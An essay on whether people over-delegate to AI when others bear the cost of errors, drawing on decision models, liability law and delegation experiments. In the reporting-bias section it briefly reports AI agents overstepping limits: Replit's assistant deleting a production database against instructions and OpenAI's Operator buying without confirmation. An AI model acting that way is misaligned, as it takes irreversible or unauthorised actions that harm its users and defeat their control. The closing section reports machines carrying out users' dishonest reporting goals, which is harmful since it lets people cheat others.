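# Who Bears the Cost as a Predictor of Over-Delegation to AI

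## The claim and what would test it

Delegating to an AI system means giving it the authority to carry out a task on someone's behalf, roughly as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how such handovers go wrong, defines it. The task can be a judgment, such as which applicants to interview, or an action, such as paying an invoice. The person or organisation that hands it over is the delegator. Delegators sometimes hand over more than the system's reliability warrants. One explanation is that they do so mostly when somebody else would bear the consequences of a mistake, or when little seems to be at stake for them.

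Suppose a bookkeeper has an AI system fill in a tax return. One return in fifty contains an error that brings a $1,000 penalty, and a short check that costs $10 of the bookkeeper's time would catch it. The bookkeeper pays any penalty on their own return, but a client's contract leaves all penalties on the client's return with the client. If the explanation is right and nothing else differs between the two cases, the bookkeeper is more likely to skip the check on the client's return.

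### When delegation becomes over-delegation

Over-delegation means giving an AI system more work, or checking it less, than is justified by its reliability and the total losses from its errors, including losses to other people. An unchecked return has an expected loss of $20 (one fiftieth of $1,000) and the check costs $10, so skipping the check is over-delegation whoever pays the penalty. If the penalty were $200, the expected loss would be $4, and skipping the check would make sense even if the bookkeeper did it every time for every client.

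Frequent delegation is not by itself evidence of over-delegation. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had logged over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Passengers delegate all of the driving and people outside the car share the risk, but those figures make it hard to call this over-delegation. Refusing a safer system also does harm, as *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) points out about resistance to self-driving cars.

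Researchers who study AI advice usually use the term "reliance", and most consider it appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. In some experiments, a person with AI advice does worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance. Yet most of the measured loss in those experiments comes from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as too much reliance.

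Their alternative looks only at cases where the person's initial judgment and the AI's recommendation differ. The reliance level is the probability of going with the AI in those cases:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own judgment)

Guo and colleagues compare a person's reliance level, γ, with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks whichever recommendation has the higher expected payoff. A person with a higher γ than this over-relies on the AI, and one with a lower γ under-relies. They then measure the lost payoff and split it into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions, even if the overall frequency is right. The split matters here because bad outcomes alone don't show whether a delegator trusts the AI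 too much or trusts it about the right amount but can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Not everyone accepts payoff as the standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of how researchers measure reliance on AI, argues that following an accurate system on every decision is inappropriate even when it improves performance, because the user is merely complying. Judged by payoff, constant compliance is fine if the user has nothing to add. Payoff is a better measure for over-delegation because its definition counts losses, but the payoff must include everyone's gains and losses. Otherwise, a bookkeeper who considered only personal gains would look rational while leaving clients to pay $1,000 penalties.

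The benchmark also needs a measure of reliability, and average accuracy is a poor one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. With the predictable agent, a delegator can check only the tasks where it tends to fail. With the random one, the delegator must check everything or risk missing errors. The paper scored 15 models on twelve measures, covering whether an agent behaves the same way twice, copes with small disturbances, signals when it is likely to be wrong, and keeps its failures mild. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy climbed. These results predate the models of autumn 2026, so the present gap may differ. Still, a delegator who took rising accuracy for rising reliability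 would delegate too much, even without considering who bears the cost. Such misjudged reliability, a belief that the AI is right more often than it is, is the main rival to the explanation from cost.

### Three predictions

The claim combines three predictions, and some could be true while others are false. Below, "third party" means anyone harmed by an error who did not choose to delegate, and "stakes" means the size of the loss if the AI errs.

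| Prediction | What should turn up if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party prediction | More over-delegation when a third party pays, with the AI's reliability and the size of the loss held fixed | Equal or greater care with other people's losses |
| Low-stakes prediction | More over-delegation when the stakes feel low to the delegator | Over-delegation that stays level or grows as the felt stakes rise |
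| Restraint prediction | Delegators hold back, or check closely, when a large loss would be their own | Delegators who routinely leave large losses of their own to an AI, beyond what its reliability justifies |

The low-stakes prediction is the easiest to confirm by mistake. People surely delegate more when little is at stake, and they are often right to, as with the $200 penalty. The prediction is supported only if they delegate more than the benchmark. If a loss is small and falls entirely on the delegator, skipping the check does little damage overall. Low felt stakes can therefore lead to serious over-delegation only if the delegator has underestimated the loss or most of it falls on someone else.

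The restraint prediction is about a tendency, so one person losing a fortune to unchecked AI advice would not refute it, but a high rate of such behaviour would. Even then, the cost explanation could be partly right, because someone who believes the AI almost never errs will delegate decisions about their own fortune as readily as decisions about a stranger's. Beliefs about the AI do seem to matter a good deal. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites earlier work on four factors behind willingness to delegate (motivation, difficulty, risk and trust), in which trust correlated most strongly with people's preferences. However, that result is about willingness to delegate rather than over-delegation, and the trust may be warranted.

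### The willingness brake

The restraint prediction is important to the debate over how fast AI will take on consequential work. A capable system has no autonomy until somebody grants it, so people's reluctance might hold AI autonomy well below what the technology allows. This supposed limit, the willingness brake, is separate from the limits of AI's abilities. A hospital that rejects a diagnostic system because it misses tumours is responding to a limit of ability. If the hospital still refuses once the system matches its radiologists, the cause is the willingness brake, and perhaps also algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment even when the algorithm does at least as well. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, gives an everyday example of the brake. The students allowed the agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work but demanded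 confirmation before irreversible actions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the strongest published case that AI will continue to spread slowly in high-consequence tasks. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, starts from a list of about 50 applications that make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk scores. Most of these still use simple, decades-old statistical models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the lag largely to safety, because nobody can anticipate every condition in which a complex model will be used. They cite a sepsis prediction tool from the health-records company Epic, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed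 antibiotics, which happens only after someone suspects an infection. Regulation adds to the caution. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limits how fast developers can scale up testing on real roads.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since maintained their position and stated its limits. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as self-improving AI. A May 2026 essay in their newsletter, also named *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledges that attackers can cause harm without waiting for slow organisational adoption.

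The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The paper objects that they look only at the most conservative actors, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. On this view, the hospital committee that spends months vetting a sepsis tool has become irrelevant because the hospital's doctors already use chatbots.

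Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that such figures lump trivial uses with serious ones. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect doctors to hand their decisions to ChatGPT, because of malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices.

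These numbers are old by the standards of the field, and neither side's figures measure over-delegation. In the AI Futures Project's medical example, a doctor enters a treatment plan and asks the AI for red flags, which adds a check without removing any. The sepsis tool fits poorly in an argument about caution because hospitals used it, and the patients whose sepsis it missed were exposed to harm.

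Narayanan and Kapoor rely on guardrails such as malpractice liability, which makes the doctor pay for harm to the patient. Such liability raises the delegator's cost share, the part of the loss that falls on the delegator, including fines, damages and lost reputation. If the third-party and restraint predictions both hold, the willingness brake should work where such rules exist and weaken where the law leaves the loss with someone else. If the restraint prediction fails, the brake may be weak even for people risking their own money, and AI autonomy would then depend mostly on what the systems can do and what regulators permit.

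### Four senses of bearing the cost

"Who pays" can mean several things. Suppose the bookkeeper works for an accounting firm, and a client's return goes out unchecked with the $1,000 error. The client suffers the harm, the firm is legally liable, and the office manager blames the junior employee who signed the form. The partner who abolished the checks had expected the firm's insurer to pay.

Only the share of the cost the partner expected to bear can explain the delegation, because the partner decided before anybody was harmed, sued or blamed. Most evidence concerns the client, the firm or the junior instead. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. That defence would leave the reader to bear the consequences of an error. If Google expected it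 to succeed when it launched the summaries, its expected share of the cost was low at that point, whatever the court later decided. The ruling should change what companies expect.

People can also be blamed for outcomes they don't control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against the "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for an arrangement in which people without meaningful control over an outcome are included merely to absorb liability. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) identifies the same danger in the popular advice to name one human owner for every AI agent. That owner may be an employee who signed off on a system without having designed it and has little power to stop it. This arrangement leaves the organisation's legal exposure unchanged, but the manager can expect to lose less personally because a subordinate can be blamed instead.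 Delegating to feel or appear less responsible is called responsibility shifting, and it can drive over-delegation even when the delegator's own employer stands to lose money.

### Base rates and reporting bias

Testing the third-party prediction requires base rates, meaning how often people delegate at others' risk and how often at their own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search of news and court records finds 90 failures in which third parties bore the loss and 10 in which the delegator did. If people had delegated 9 million times at others' risk and only 100,000 times at their own, the failure rates would be 10 per million and 100 per million. The evidence would then count against the prediction, even though the raw counts appear to support it.

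Usage surveys seldom supply the right denominator for a failure rate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. A failure rate per user would therefore be very different from a failure rate per hour, and neither figure indicates who would have borne the consequences of a mistake. A failure also doesn't always mean over-delegation. In the example with the $200 penalty, one unchecked return in fifty goes wrong, but skipping the check is still the right policy.

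Reporting bias makes matters worse, probably by hiding more of the failures that hurt the user than of those that hurt third parties. An injured third party has somebody to sue or complain about, while a person who loses savings by following a chatbot's advice may have no promising defendant, may be embarrassed, and often stays silent. If half of the failures that hurt third parties came to light but only one in twenty of the self-inflicted ones, the 90 known third-party cases would represent 180 real ones, and the 10 known self-inflicted cases would represent 200.

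Self-inflicted losses do get reported when they are dramatic enough. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In both incidents the system exceeded its authority, so they are weak evidence that the users meant to delegate too much.

Controlled experiments avoid both problems because the experimenter sees every decision, including the ones that end well. But their stakes are usually small, so they provide the weakest evidence about the large personal losses that the restraint prediction is about.

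## Why the delegator's share of the loss should matter

Checking an AI system's work takes the delegator time and effort, no matter who would suffer from an error. If other people would bear most of the loss, a delegator who considers only their own interests gains little from checking and will do less of it. A simple model of AI advice shows how large this effect could be and how much ordinary concern for others would reduce it.

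### When to accept the AI's answer

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who receives an answer from an AI and can either accept it or work out the answer alone. A correct outcome brings a reward γ and an error brings a penalty β. Working alone also costs effort λ, whether or not the result is right. If P_AI is the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that the person is, the expected payoffs are:

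Accepting: P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β

Working alone: P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ

The person accepts when the first payoff is at least as large as the second. Collecting the terms gives (γ + β)·P_AI − β ≥ (γ + β)·P_H − β − λ. The two −β terms cancel, and dividing by γ + β leaves the decision rule:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The sum γ + β is the difference in payoff between being right and being wrong, so λ/(γ + β) is how much accuracy the person will give up to avoid the effort. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had derived the same rule, with the reward fixed at 1, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020). Both versions assume a rational person who knows how likely the AI is to be right.

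Suppose the person is right 95% of the time, loses 1 unit to effort, gains 2 for a right answer and loses 98 for a wrong one. The person then accepts any AI that is right at least 94% of the time, because 0.95 − 1/100 = 0.94. Holstein and colleagues define overreliance as accepting an AI less accurate than oneself, and they point out that the temptation to do so disappears only if the loss from effort is zero. Over-delegation is a looser standard because it counts that loss. Accepting an AI that is right 94.5% of the time saves 1 unit of effort and loses half a unit through extra errors, so it is a sensible trade.

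Higher stakes raise the accuracy the person requires of the AI, but never above the person's own accuracy of 0.95. If the penalty rises from 98 to 998, the threshold moves from 0.94 to 0.949. This matters for the willingness brake because an informed delegator who cares about average results should hand over even the gravest decisions once the AI is as accurate as they are. Reluctance beyond that point needs some other cause, such as algorithm aversion, risk aversion, or a suspicion that the AI's rare errors are worse than a person's. That suspicion can be reasonable, since the model gives every error the same penalty. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) attributes people's reluctance to delegate very high-stakes tasks to the combination of severe consequences and unreliable agents. If the agents became reliable, severity alone would be a weaker reason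 to refuse.

### Dividing the penalty

Holstein and colleagues do not ask who suffers the penalty. The extension that follows is not in their paper. Let s be the delegator's cost share, so that an error costs the delegator sβ and costs other people the remaining (1 − s)β. The delegator still receives the reward and still supplies the effort. A delegator who ignores other people's losses now accepts when:

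P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + sβ)

In the example, a delegator who bears all 98 units of the penalty still requires an AI that is right 94% of the time. One who bears only 3 of the 98 units has 5 units at stake (the 3 plus the reward of 2) and accepts an AI that is right 75% of the time, since 0.95 − 1/5 = 0.75.

If both delegators have an AI that is right 80% of the time, the one who bears the whole loss works alone. The one who bears 3 units accepts the AI's answer, which saves 1 unit of effort but raises the chance of an error from 5% to 20%. Each additional error causes a total loss of 100 units, including the lost reward, so the expected loss grows by 15 units. The delegator bears only 0.75 units of that increase and, after saving 1 unit of effort, gains 0.25 units overall. People who had no part in the decision bear the other 14.25 units.

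The two delegators behave differently only if the AI's accuracy is between 75% and 94%. With a worse AI, both work alone, and with a better one, both are right to accept. An experiment with an AI outside this range would find no effect of cost share even if the third-party prediction were true. This kind of over-delegation also disappears from a task once the AI becomes good enough at it, even if nobody becomes more careful.

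Holstein and colleagues expect over-delegation to be greatest in fields such as medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads leave little time for independent effort and pay may not reflect its value. Many of the errors in those fields hurt patients, clients or users, so unless malpractice rules correct for this, the delegator's small share of the loss could further weaken the incentive to make that effort.

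They propose a bonus for people who work out a correct answer alone, and they also tested it in an experiment. In the extended model, a bonus can substitute for a larger share of the loss. Paying 1 unit per correct independent answer brings the delegator who bears 3 of the 98 back to a threshold of exactly 0.94. But somebody has to fund the bonus and be able to tell independent work from a copied answer.

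### Concern for the people harmed

Few people are as indifferent as the delegator in that example. Suppose the delegator gives other people's losses a weight a, where 0 means indifference and 1 means that a stranger's loss feels as bad as their own. The felt penalty is then (s + a(1 − s))β. With a weight of 0.3, the 95 units that fall on others feel like 28.5. Adding the delegator's own 3 gives 31.5, and the threshold returns to about 0.92.

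| Delegator | Felt penalty | Lowest AI accuracy accepted if effort is 1 | Lowest AI accuracy accepted if effort is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears all 98 | 98 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Bears 3, weight 0.3 | 31.5 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Bears 3, weight 0.05 | 7.75 | 0.85 | Any |
| Bears 3, weight 0 | 3 | 0.75 | Any |

When doing the task oneself takes little effort, a delegator with modest concern for others is therefore almost as restrained as one who bears the whole loss. Even a delegator who gives a stranger's loss a twentieth of the weight of their own would reject the AI that is right 80% of the time. The third-party prediction amounts to the claim that this weight is below 1. But at a weight of 0.3, the delegator's choices differ from those of someone who bears the whole loss only when the AI's accuracy is between 92% and 94%, so a study that finds no difference may not have tested that range.

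Concern for the person who bears the loss does less to prevent over-delegation when doing the work independently is laborious. Suppose the work takes 10 units of effort, and using an AI that is right 80% of the time adds 15 units of expected loss for someone else. A delegator who gives that person's losses a weight of 0.3 counts the added loss as only 4.5 units, so they accept the AI to save 10. The third-party effect should therefore be easier to find in long, tedious checks, such as reading every case cited in a legal brief, than in quick ones, such as glancing at a single figure.

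### How liability returns the loss

Economists use the term moral hazard for taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. In the standard example, a driver whose insurer pays for every scratch has less reason to park carefully. Moral hazard doesn't require bad intentions. The delegator with the 0.75 threshold may wish nobody harm and still stop checking when it is no longer worth the effort to them.

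*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) separates two situations that call for different rules. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool suffers from its mistakes, and so has a reason to adjust how far to rely on it. A patient whose doctor uses AI to read scans, or a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car, may not know that an AI is involved. These people can't protect themselves, so the law has to give the developer and the deployer (the person or organisation using the system) a reason to protect them. The law on human agents has long faced a similar problem. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that principals could more easily impose costs on outsiders if they could keep the profitable deals their agents made and disown the bad ones.

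The Harvard economist Steven Shavell has surveyed the standard analysis of how liability affects care, and credits its basic results to work that Brown published in 1973. In the model that Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out, a potential injurer spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h then happens with probability p(x). The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Courts can apply either of two main rules:

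- Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful they were. Their own expected cost is then x + p(x)h, the same sum that society wants to minimise, so they choose the best level of care.
- Under negligence, the injurer pays only if their care fell below a standard that the court sets. If the court sets the standard at the best level, meeting it is cheaper than falling short and risking the whole loss.

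In the bookkeeper example from the first section, an unchecked return carries an expected penalty of $20, and a check costs $10. If the law moves the penalty from the client to the bookkeeper, the check becomes worthwhile for the bookkeeper under strict liability. The same is true under negligence if the court regards the check as reasonable care.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) first showed that the two rules differ in how much they encourage people to delegate in the first place. Suppose that using the AI saves a bookkeeper $11 of work per return, but checking its output takes $10 of work. The check misses one error in ten, which leaves an expected loss of $2 per return, while returns prepared by hand contain no such errors. Under negligence, a bookkeeper who checks owes nothing for the remaining errors, so she gains $1 per return and hands every return to the AI.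 Under strict liability, she would lose $1 per return, so she would prepare the returns by hand. Negligence can therefore lead to too much delegation even when people check carefully.

This is a practical problem because negligence is the usual rule. Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, a restriction that Shavell (2018) criticises in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. As AI delegation becomes more common, strict liability will be harder to apply under that test. A negligence claim can, however, cover the choice of system. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* discusses negligent selection, the failure to take reasonable care in choosing an agent who then harms a third party.

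Markets can sometimes shift the loss back to the delegator without a court. In Shavell's analysis, customers who can see how risky a firm's product is will pay less for a risky one, so the firm takes care to protect its price. If the bookkeeper's clients knew which returns went unchecked, they would want a $20 discount on those returns, so the $10 check would pay for itself. But if clients can't tell careful bookkeepers from careless ones, no bookkeeper can charge more for checking, and without liability none will check. Strangers such as the cyclist buy nothing from the delegator, so they can't demand a lower price for the risk.

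*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to firms that deploy many AI agents. In the model, each firm decides how much to spend on verification by weighing the cost against its "priced liability wedge", the degree to which unverified risk affects its own profits. Firms verify more when the wedge is larger. As it approaches zero, verification falls to the minimum feasible level and firms deploy large numbers of unmonitored agents. These results follow from the assumption that firms maximise profit, so they predict over-delegation but are not evidence that it occurs.

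It also matters whom the law holds liable. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model an expert, such as a doctor, who can consult an AI before a risky decision and can pay to verify what it reports. If the expert is liable for harm to the patient, the expert's incentives to choose a treatment and supervise the AI are the best for society. If the developer is liable, the expert has an extra reason to use the AI, because using it shifts liability to the developer if the patient is harmed, but the developer also has a reason to make the system more accurate. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only where this leads to necessary supervision, so the best rule may change as the technology improves.

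In their model, the expert dislikes harming the patient even when someone else is liable, partly out of concern for the patient and partly to protect their own reputation. Under developer liability, an expert may foresee having too little incentive to supervise the AI and avoid using it for fear of a bad outcome. A lower legal share of the loss can therefore sometimes reduce delegation, the opposite of the third-party prediction.

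### When the loss never comes back

Liability raises the delegator's share of the loss only if a claim succeeds and the delegator pays it. Shavell describes several ways this can fail, and they apply to AI with little adjustment.

Some harm goes undetected or can't be traced to its source. An applicant wrongly rejected by an AI screening tool may never learn of the error. The delegator's expected penalty is then the damages multiplied by the chance of having to pay them. In the numerical example, if the delegator must pay all 98 units but is held liable for only about one error in 33, the expected penalty is 3 and the threshold falls back to 0.75. Shavell proposes raising the damages in proportion, so that an injurer who is held liable half the time pays double. At one in 33, the damages would have to exceed 3,200 units, which few courts would award and few delegators could pay.

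Tracing responsibility is likely to become harder as agents hand work to other agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law must first connect each action of an AI to a human principal, which is difficult when agents copy themselves, work in swarms and vanish after finishing a task. Even if investigators find someone, it may be the wrong person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

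Other victims know about the harm but do not claim, because suing costs more than they would recover. Shavell gives the example of a harm of 100 that is certain to happen unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which reduces the probability to 1%. If a lawsuit costs the victim 200, the injurer knows the victim won't sue, so the injurer takes no care and the harm occurs. If the threat of a suit were credible, the total expected cost would be only 4. An AI system that makes the same small error against thousands of customers fits this pattern well, unless they can sue together. People also need to know whom to complain to. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) identifies 30 artifacts in which an agent's effects on third parties were clearly visible, but these rarely gave the people affected notice or a way to challenge the agent's action.

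A delegator may also be unable to pay for the loss, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. A bookkeeper with only $400 that a court could seize faces an expected loss of $8 on an unchecked return, less than the $10 a check costs. Making the employer liable for the bookkeeper's errors can solve this, since the firm has more to lose and can insist on the check. Compulsory insurance can also help, but only if the insurer observes how much checking goes on. It will then charge about $20 more for each unchecked return, which restores the incentive to check. Otherwise, it will charge careful and careless customers the same premium, and full cover would remove that incentive. Shavell shows that insurers and their customers tend to settle on partial cover in this case, which leaves the customer with part of the loss and therefore a reason to take care.

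European law is still unsettled on who bears these losses. De Chiara and colleagues report that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to AI products. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have presumed AI operators to be at fault for a broad range of damage, but the European Commission withdrew it in an October 2025 notice, cited in *Insuring the Fallback* (2026). A delegator's share of the loss can therefore vary a good deal by country and kind of harm, even for the same AI and task.

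### Carelessness and misjudged reliability

Bearing the whole loss does not help a delegator who overestimates the AI's accuracy. The delegator who bears all 98 units requires 94% accuracy. If this delegator believes the AI is right 96% of the time when it is right only 80% of the time, they accept its answers. Doing so saves 1 unit of effort and adds 15 units of expected loss, the same as when most of the loss fell on others, except that the delegator now bears all of it.

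No penalty, however large, would change this delegator's mind, because the threshold can never rise above their own accuracy of 95% and they think the AI does better than that. They would stop delegating if they learned the AI's true accuracy. That information wouldn't change the decision of the delegator who bears 3 of the 98 units, who already knows that the AI is right 80% of the time and delegates anyway. Only a larger cost share, a bonus or more concern for others would change that decision.

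Since the total loss is 15 units in both cases, we can't tell from the damage alone which kind of delegator caused it. A good test must either measure what people believe about the AI or change who bears the loss while keeping those beliefs fixed.

The two causes may be connected in practice. A delegator who bears the whole loss would gain 14 units per decision from learning the AI's true accuracy and so has a strong reason to test it first, while the indifferent delegator would gain nothing because the answer wouldn't change the decision. People who delegate at others' expense may also hear less about the errors and so overestimate the AI for longer. Bearing a low share of the loss could then cause misjudged reliability as well as carelessness, and an experiment that told everyone the AI's accuracy would miss that part of the effect.

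A personal stake also may not make people judge risks accurately. In *Beyond Liability*, Parisi and Luppi (2009) argue that people take excessive risks despite the threat of liability, even when they have accurate statistics, because they think the risks are less likely to materialise for themselves than for others. In a later formal model, Luppi and Parisi (2016) find that shielding optimists from liability may often correct their behaviour better than holding them liable. Neither work is about AI, but the same bias could lead a delegator who knows that an AI fails one time in five to expect the failures to happen to somebody else. The restraint prediction could then fail even among well-informed people with a great deal to lose.

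## Experiments on handing over decisions that affect other people

In the model above, the delegators' only reason to accept a less accurate AI was to save themselves effort. When a decision affects other people, delegators can also accept one to avoid guilt or blame. Economists and psychologists studied how people shift responsibility to each other before they studied how people shift it to machines.

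### Handing the choice to another person

Many of these experiments use the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, let players hire agents to make the division for them. Recipients received significantly less than when players divided the money themselves, often close to nothing.

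Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured who gets punished when a decision is delegated. Groups of four students shared 20 points. Player A could choose an equal split of 5 points each, or an unequal one that gave 9 points each to A and B and 1 point to each of the two receivers. A could also leave the choice to B. In some sessions, a receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others. When A delegated and B chose the unequal split, receivers punished mainly B and punished A very little. A delegated three times as often in these sessions as in sessions without punishment. About 40% of the Bs chose the unequal split, enough to make delegating the most profitable option for A.

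In one variant, A could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40% chance of producing the unequal split. Delegating to the die reduced the blame on A, but by less than delegating to a person did. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that blame shifts even to an intermediary who can only choose between two unfair outcomes, but not to one who only triggers a random draw. A delegate therefore seems to need some choice of its own to absorb blame, even if all its options are unfair. An AI system falls between a die and a person, so these results don't establish how much blame it would absorb.

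In 2016, Mary Steffel and two colleagues compared choices people make for themselves with choices they make for others. According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when making it for someone else. The delegate's expertise mattered less than whether the delegate could take on the responsibility. A delegator who mainly wants to be rid of a choice has little reason to ask how good the delegate is, which could easily lead to over-delegation. But people may not see an AI as able to take on responsibility.

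### Choosing between two donations

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested this with a choice between two real donations. By default, $5 went to the Against Malaria Foundation for a mosquito net to protect one child. Participants could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in ten, and the choice never affected participants' own pay.

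Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision. They were randomly offered either an AI or another participant as the delegate. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity received the money. Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI, a neural network, on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. They told participants nothing about how it worked or how good it was.

The first study had 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe. Half chose which charity would receive a donation, and the other half chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy. The second study used representative samples of 894 Germans and 3,949 Americans. The donation was real for some participants and hypothetical for others. A smaller follow-up in the United States tested whether people avoided the human delegate for fear of burdening that person.

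| Setting | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| First study, real donations | 17% | 6.75% |
| Second study, all participants | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Second study, hypothetical donations | 25.9% | 20.7% |
| Second study, real donations | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Follow-up, real donations | 18.6% | 11% |

People delegated more to the AI than to a human stranger in every setting. Telling them that the human delegate had already decided, and would have nothing further to do, made almost no difference (11.6% against 11%). Most participants still made the decision themselves, including about 70% of the group that delegated most, which had an AI delegate and a real donation.

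If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should delegate more when the consequences are real. With an AI they did, but only by about four percentage points. With a human delegate, the rate fell by almost five points, which Hüholt and Szech had not expected. They suggest that people feel a duty to decide themselves if some human has to do it, but see an AI as a different kind of procedure. The fall with a human delegate also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that people delegated to the AI to save work. Delegating saved work only in the real version, because participants in the hypothetical version never had to pick a charity even if they kept the decision. This was equally true for both kinds of delegate, so a wish to save work should have increased delegation to humans too.

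The rise fits poorly with the low-stakes prediction that people are most careless when little seems to be at stake for them. Participants had no money at stake in either version, but real donations added the burden of deciding which children to help, and participants delegated to the AI more often. Those who found the decision very difficult also delegated more often than those who found it very easy (41% against 16.8% in the second study), so indifference is unlikely to be the main reason. However, having to destroy a voucher rather than award a donation made no significant difference in the first study.

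Participants who delegated the decision rated their own responsibility for the outcome about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than those who kept it, and a further 0.24 points lower if the delegate was an AI. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that the causation could run either way, because people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

Their evidence on beliefs is stronger because it compares randomly assigned groups, which should not have differed in their opinions of AI beforehand. All participants in the second study rated how well an AI can make decisions of this kind, again on a five-point scale. When the available delegate was an AI, the average rating was 2.63 with hypothetical donations and 2.81 with real ones, compared with 2.47 in both cases when the delegate was a person. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people who want to hand over a real decision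 convince themselves that the AI is better at making such decisions.

The shift is small, and the average stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Still, it complicates the distinction between carelessness and misjudged reliability, because wanting to avoid responsibility could itself cause the misjudgment. Participants also gave their ratings after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice. To learn whether delegators sincerely overestimate an AI, researchers should therefore ask them to rate it before they know they can delegate to it.

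The reasons people gave in the first study are consistent with both readings. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 30 wrote that it would make a better decision and 13 that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, 1 wrote that the person would decide better and 12 that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Equal numbers of people were offered each delegate, so about as many gave responsibility as their reason with either, and most of the additional delegation to the AI came from people who said it would decide better. They had no information about this AI to support that claim. They may have been making excuses, as Hüholt and Szech suspect, or they may have been impressed by chatbots.

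None of this amounts to over-delegation. The choice between the charities has no agreed right answer, and the AI imitated the participants who had decided for themselves, so the children probably did about as well with the AI deciding as they would have with a typical participant.

### Cheating through a machine

Other experiments give the delegator something to gain. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a task in which participants privately observe ten die rolls and report them. Each reported point pays one cent, so always reporting a six earns 60 cents, against an average of 35 for an honest report. Some participants made the reports themselves and others had a machine do it, with instructions in one of three forms:

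- Participants who set rules told the machine which number to report for each possible roll. About 75% of them were honest.
- Participants who chose training data picked one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest. About 50% chose honestly.
- Participants who set a goal turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only 12–16% were honest.

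About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls, but fewer were honest when they delegated the reporting to AI. Köbis and colleagues attribute the decline to people feeling less bad about lying when they don't have to state the lie themselves. Someone who writes a rule that turns a one into a six can't avoid noticing that it is a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to specify what to misreport.

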